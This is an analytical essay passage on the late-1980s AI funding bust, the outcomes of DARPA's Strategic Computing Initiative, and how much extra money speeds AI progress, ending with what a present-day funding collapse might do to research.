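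Many start-ups disappeared, though the best-known companies declined slowly. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989 and lost its stock market listing in 1993, but a successor operated until at least 2007. A British company bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference Corporation was sold in 1999, and IntelliCorp sold its assets only in 2019. Rule-based processing became a standard feature of database software, including Oracle's. Counts of the AI market no longer included revenue from it, so they would have fallen even where use of the technology did not.

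### How deep was the bust?

Senator puts commercial investment in 1985 at around $1 billion. Roland and Shiman cite a US Department of Commerce estimate that the worldwide market for AI systems was about $900 million in 1994. Together, these figures suggest a fall of only 10%, or about 35% after inflation.

But the comparison cannot show how deep the bust was. The 1985 figure is for money companies invested, while the 1994 figure is for sales, and an industry can invest heavily while selling very little. There could also have been a much higher peak and a much lower trough between the two dates. The 1994 estimate does show that a commercial AI market still existed after the bust.

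Even estimates of the same market differ. The Commerce Department attributed about $600 million, two-thirds of its 1994 total, to North America. According to a 1997 review cited by the National Research Council, the North American market for expert systems was worth roughly $250 million, about 70% of the commercial AI market, which implies a total of about $360 million. The gap seems more likely to reflect different definitions than a 40% decline in three years.

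*Communications of the ACM* reports that Cyc, a project to encode common-sense knowledge, received more than $500 million from MCC, an industrial consortium. This figure is also doubtful, because it would be half the cost of the entire SCI. It probably refers to the consortium's whole budget.

Conference papers provide a rough yearly measure. An annual meeting that accepted only AI applications already in use had 30 papers when it began in 1989, 16 in both 1993 and 1994, and 18 in 1996, by Senator's count. Organisers decide how many papers to accept, so these counts are only weak evidence of a large decline followed by stability. The number of AI-related patents in the United States grew throughout this period, from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed.

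There is little evidence on federal AI funding in the 1990s. DARPA's budget for basic research in information science fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a cut of 37%, or about 45% after inflation. This budget covered AI, microelectronics and software research, so funding for AI alone could have fallen by more or less than that. DARPA also funded AI through applied programmes, including one for intelligent systems and software that received roughly $60 million in 1995.

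Drew McDermott's worst case came only partly true. The land vehicle project ended, many start-ups failed and the Fifth Generation project did not put Japan ahead of the United States. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that events unfolded just as McDermott had described, but researchers could still get money for AI, including from DARPA. Haigh's case is stronger for interest in the field, because by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak.

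Haigh warns that this decline may not reflect what happened outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. This shows that the winter was not worldwide, although Haigh gives no amounts and South Korea's spending may have been too small to offset American cuts.

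## How far does more money bring more progress in AI?

More money probably speeds up AI research, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The effect depends on what researchers can do with the money. Current methods improve fairly predictably with extra computing power, which did little for the expert systems of the 1980s. So a loss of funding would probably slow progress more today than it did then.

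### Why the effect is hard to measure

Funding and progress often rise together, but promising results also attract money. DEC was already using XCON before the rush to start expert-systems companies, so that boom was partly a result of progress.

Results can also take decades to appear. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker worked on DARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon, where they treated speech recognition as a search for the most probable sequence of words. They then built a system at IBM that took about an hour to decode a single sentence. Their company, Dragon Systems, released a general-purpose program for continuous dictation only in 1997. The National Research Council traces that product directly to the Carnegie Mellon work, although some DARPA managers had judged the speech programme a failure two decades earlier. But IBM and later DARPA contracts also paid for some of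 the research, and the Bakers began work on the product only when they saw that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. These other factors make it very hard to say how much of the result to credit to the original grant.

Economists would describe the relationship between funding and progress as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the rate of progress when funding changes by 1%. If the elasticity were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, doubling funding would multiply the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Doubling the rate of progress would take four times the funding. The elasticity may also change over time. It could be close to zero when a field lacks a crucial idea and much higher when it mainly lacks equipment.

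### What the SCI achieved

Congress funded the SCI largely because it feared Japan, so the money was less of a response to technical success than most AI funding was. That makes the programme a fairly good test of how much progress more money brings.

The plan relied heavily on expert systems. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, according to a passage from Roland and Shiman's book that Gwern Branwen quotes in a review essay, *ARPA and SCI* (2018). The SCI aimed for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second, making them 15 times as large and at least 120 times as fast.

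Faster computers could run expert systems more quickly, but knowledge engineers still had to write the rules by hand. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules. At that pace, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,260 person-years, though better tools would have reduced the total. Branwen notes that the faster hardware did arrive and later far exceeded the SCI's targets, but the expert systems did not scale up. The number of combinations they had to consider grew too quickly, and they coped badly with raw data such as images and sound.

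The self-driving land vehicle had similar trouble. Its vision system could tell the road from the dirt beside it, but dirt on the road, shadows and patches of new asphalt confused it. The contractor, Martin Marietta, also had to pass a series of public demonstrations, so it focused on the skills each one required and neglected more general abilities. One company's software for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

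Other parts of the programme did better. Roland and Shiman found that the work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. DARPA tested the speech systems every year on common tasks, which helped good techniques spread quickly but may have narrowed the range of approaches. SCI-funded parallel computers showed that thousands of processors could work on a problem together. But they were very hard to program, and Thinking Machines, which made the best-known one, stopped building hardware.

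Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicles never did everything DARPA had promised for the land vehicle, but they were far more capable than any self-driving vehicle built before the programme. Branwen thinks the SCI's vehicles led directly to DARPA's Grand Challenge, a later competition for self-driving vehicles, and through it to Waymo's driverless taxis. If that is right, the commercial payoff came more than 30 years after the SCI began.

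The largest claimed return came from DART, a program that planned military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman mention a claim that DART justified everything the SCI had spent on AI. According to a 2002 article that Branwen cites, DART repaid 30 years of DARPA's investment in AI within months. That claim came from Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director during the war and had an obvious interest in a favourable assessment. Branwen points out that a huge saving could equally reflect how inefficient military planning had been.

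### Why did the SCI miss its main goal?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "failed for want of connection", meaning that its parts never came together in a working system. Robert Kahn, who conceived the SCI, wanted advances in research to determine which applications were possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director at the time, wanted military applications to drive the research. Their successors never settled this disagreement, and DARPA tried at least eight management schemes in ten years.

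Budget cuts also did some damage. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, spent much of his time trying to recover lost funding, and his plan for combining the programme's parts never had a proper trial. But the programme eventually spent the $1 billion that DARPA had planned, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for its overall failure.

Branwen thinks that management and politics mattered little because expert systems and autonomous robots were too hard to build with the methods and computers of the day. There is some evidence for this explanation, though it is easy to give for any failure afterwards. Computers became far faster than the SCI's planners had hoped, and expert systems still did not produce general machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman come close to Branwen's view when they concede that no plan can connect components that nobody has invented yet.

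Neural networks could have used more computing power in the 1980s, but it was too expensive. Branwen cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, as saying that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a thousandfold improvement takes 20 years. No research agency could have afforded to avoid the wait by buying a thousand times as many computers.

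DARPA may still have spent the money well. Most veterans of the SCI believed that it had made a historic contribution to computing, and Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent its funds more effectively than most government research programmes. They also suggest that DARPA may fail in 85% of what it attempts. An agency that fails that often depends on a few large successes, so the result of one programme is weak evidence about its average return.

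### Progress in the lean years

AI patenting in the United States kept growing after the funding boom ended, which suggests that progress did not depend closely on funding. The yearly number of AI-related patents grew about ninefold between 1985 and 1996, or 22% a year. The National Research Council also gives a narrower count, limited to AI, expert systems and neural networks, which rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996.

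Patents are a weak test, however. The patent rules changed in this period, and many of the patents came from research done years earlier. The largest holders were companies such as IBM and Hitachi, whose research budgets do not appear in figures for DARPA or start-ups. Total spending on AI research may therefore have fallen much less than DARPA and start-up funding did.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared about five decades of AI papers, patents, chess ratings and benchmark results with the growth of computing power and of the computing workforce. In a footnote, they say the AI winters do not look like outliers. But before 2000 their data have only one observation per decade, which is far too few to detect a six-year winter.

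### What long-run data suggest

Douglas and Verstyuk used a standard economic model in which research output equals *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8. *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and *A* covers everything else that affects productivity. In this model, doubling computing power alone raises output by about 15%, while doubling the staff alone raises it by about 74%.

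These elasticities are based on figures for the American research and development industry, not on AI data. Pay makes up about 80% of value added in that industry, and according to economic theory, this share equals the elasticity for labour in competitive markets. The remaining 20% is used as the elasticity for computing. The model also assumes that the two elasticities add up to one, so doubling both inputs always doubles output. It therefore cannot test whether larger budgets bring diminishing returns.

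The model fits the data reasonably well, but most series that grow steadily for decades will fit one another. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk note that an elasticity of 0.2 would explain this five-to-one ratio, but this is true only if the workforce did not grow. If it had grown by 5% a year, for example, the model would predict output doubling about every six and a half years. That may be why papers and patents are mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the most recent decade.

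The estimate also may not apply well to today's leading AI companies, which spend heavily on computing. By the same method, a laboratory that spent 60% of its budget on computing would have an elasticity of 0.6, three times the estimate.

The most useful finding for a funding forecast may be that almost all the growth in computing power (*K*) came from falling prices rather than increased spending. For most of AI's history, a laboratory with a flat budget could therefore buy far more computing every few years, which helps explain how research survived the lean periods.

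### Why current methods respond more to money

A faster computer added no knowledge to an expert system. A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A company with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, which improves the model's predictions without anyone writing the extra knowledge by hand.

Researchers call these regular improvements scaling laws. In the studies that Douglas and Verstyuk cite, performance usually rises in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent between 0.05 and 0.15. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the computing power improves the performance measure by about 26%. The measure is usually something like accuracy in predicting text, where a small gain can make a large difference to what a model can do. The gain is also fairly predictable, which is the important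 thing for an investor.

Better algorithms could in principle make progress less dependent on money. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic improvements had reduced the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference, and their combined effect was less than tenfold.

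They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to Transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that work equally well at any scale cut it by a combined factor of only 2.6. These factors multiply to roughly 3,400, compared with Ho's 22,000. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply.

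If this is right, much of the progress credited to better ideas depends on ever larger computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a small scale, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law. Researchers with little computing power may also miss the best ideas, because their advantage is small until someone tries them at a large scale.

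The 88% figure is much less certain than it looks. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The experiments did not test improvements in training data, which Patel and Han, in a September 2026 article, credit with most of the recent progress in this kind of training. They also did not cover reasoning models, which use extra computing to work through a problem before answering.

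Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole from the use of AI, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google credited the model's above-trend performance to more computing and organisational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). This is the company's own explanation, and it does not separate the effects of the two. In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

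The disagreement affects how much progress to expect from extra money. Skilled researchers are scarce, and training more of them takes years. If AI systems can do more of the researchers' work, a company can buy research labour by buying computing, so extra money should speed up progress more than it did before.

### What would a funding bust do now?

Senator describes three ways in which an AI boom can end.

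- **Disillusionment:** the technology falls far short of expectations, and funding dries up. Senator thinks this is what happened to expert systems.
- **Realism:** enthusiasm fades slowly as people learn what the technology can and cannot do, and it becomes one tool among many.
- **Explosion:** the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

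Senator hopes for a slow deflation and considers it by far the most likely path, but does not rule out an explosion. He also warns that competition could lead companies to deploy AI carelessly and cause a disaster, which would lead to heavy regulation and a loss of funding. A bust could therefore come even if the technology worked well.

The present boom is far larger than the one in the 1980s. Senator compares about $1 billion of commercial investment in expert systems in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, about 86 times as much after inflation. Hardware suppliers are also much stronger. Small companies sold Lisp machines mainly to research laboratories, while Nvidia and other very large companies make today's AI chips.

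AI companies also have far more revenue now. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). At that rate, Anthropic alone takes in as much in five days as the whole world market for AI systems was worth in 1994, by the Commerce Department's estimate. Complete disillusionment seems less likely when customers are paying this much.

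But Anthropic's revenue does not yet cover its planned spending. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs revenue to keep growing quickly. Revenue grew by about 47% that quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before.

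Debt adds a danger that was much less important in the 1980s, when DARPA could end a contract without owing anything to lenders. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, a supplier usually invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. If the customer runs short of cash, the supplier can lose both its investment and its sales. The Bank also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

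Even a severe bust would probably not stop progress. According to a 2024 estimate, the computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If budgets stopped growing but computing power per dollar still doubled every two years, that growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year. Scaling laws imply that models would then improve much more slowly, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, gains from better algorithms would slow too.

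An actual fall in budgets would be worse, because computers lose their value quickly and companies have to keep replacing them. If the stock of computing halved while the number of researchers stayed the same, Douglas and Verstyuk's model implies that research output would fall by 13%, or by 34% with the higher elasticity of 0.6. The losses would be uneven, because companies with too many chips might rent them out cheaply, which would help university laboratories and any competitor that still had cash.
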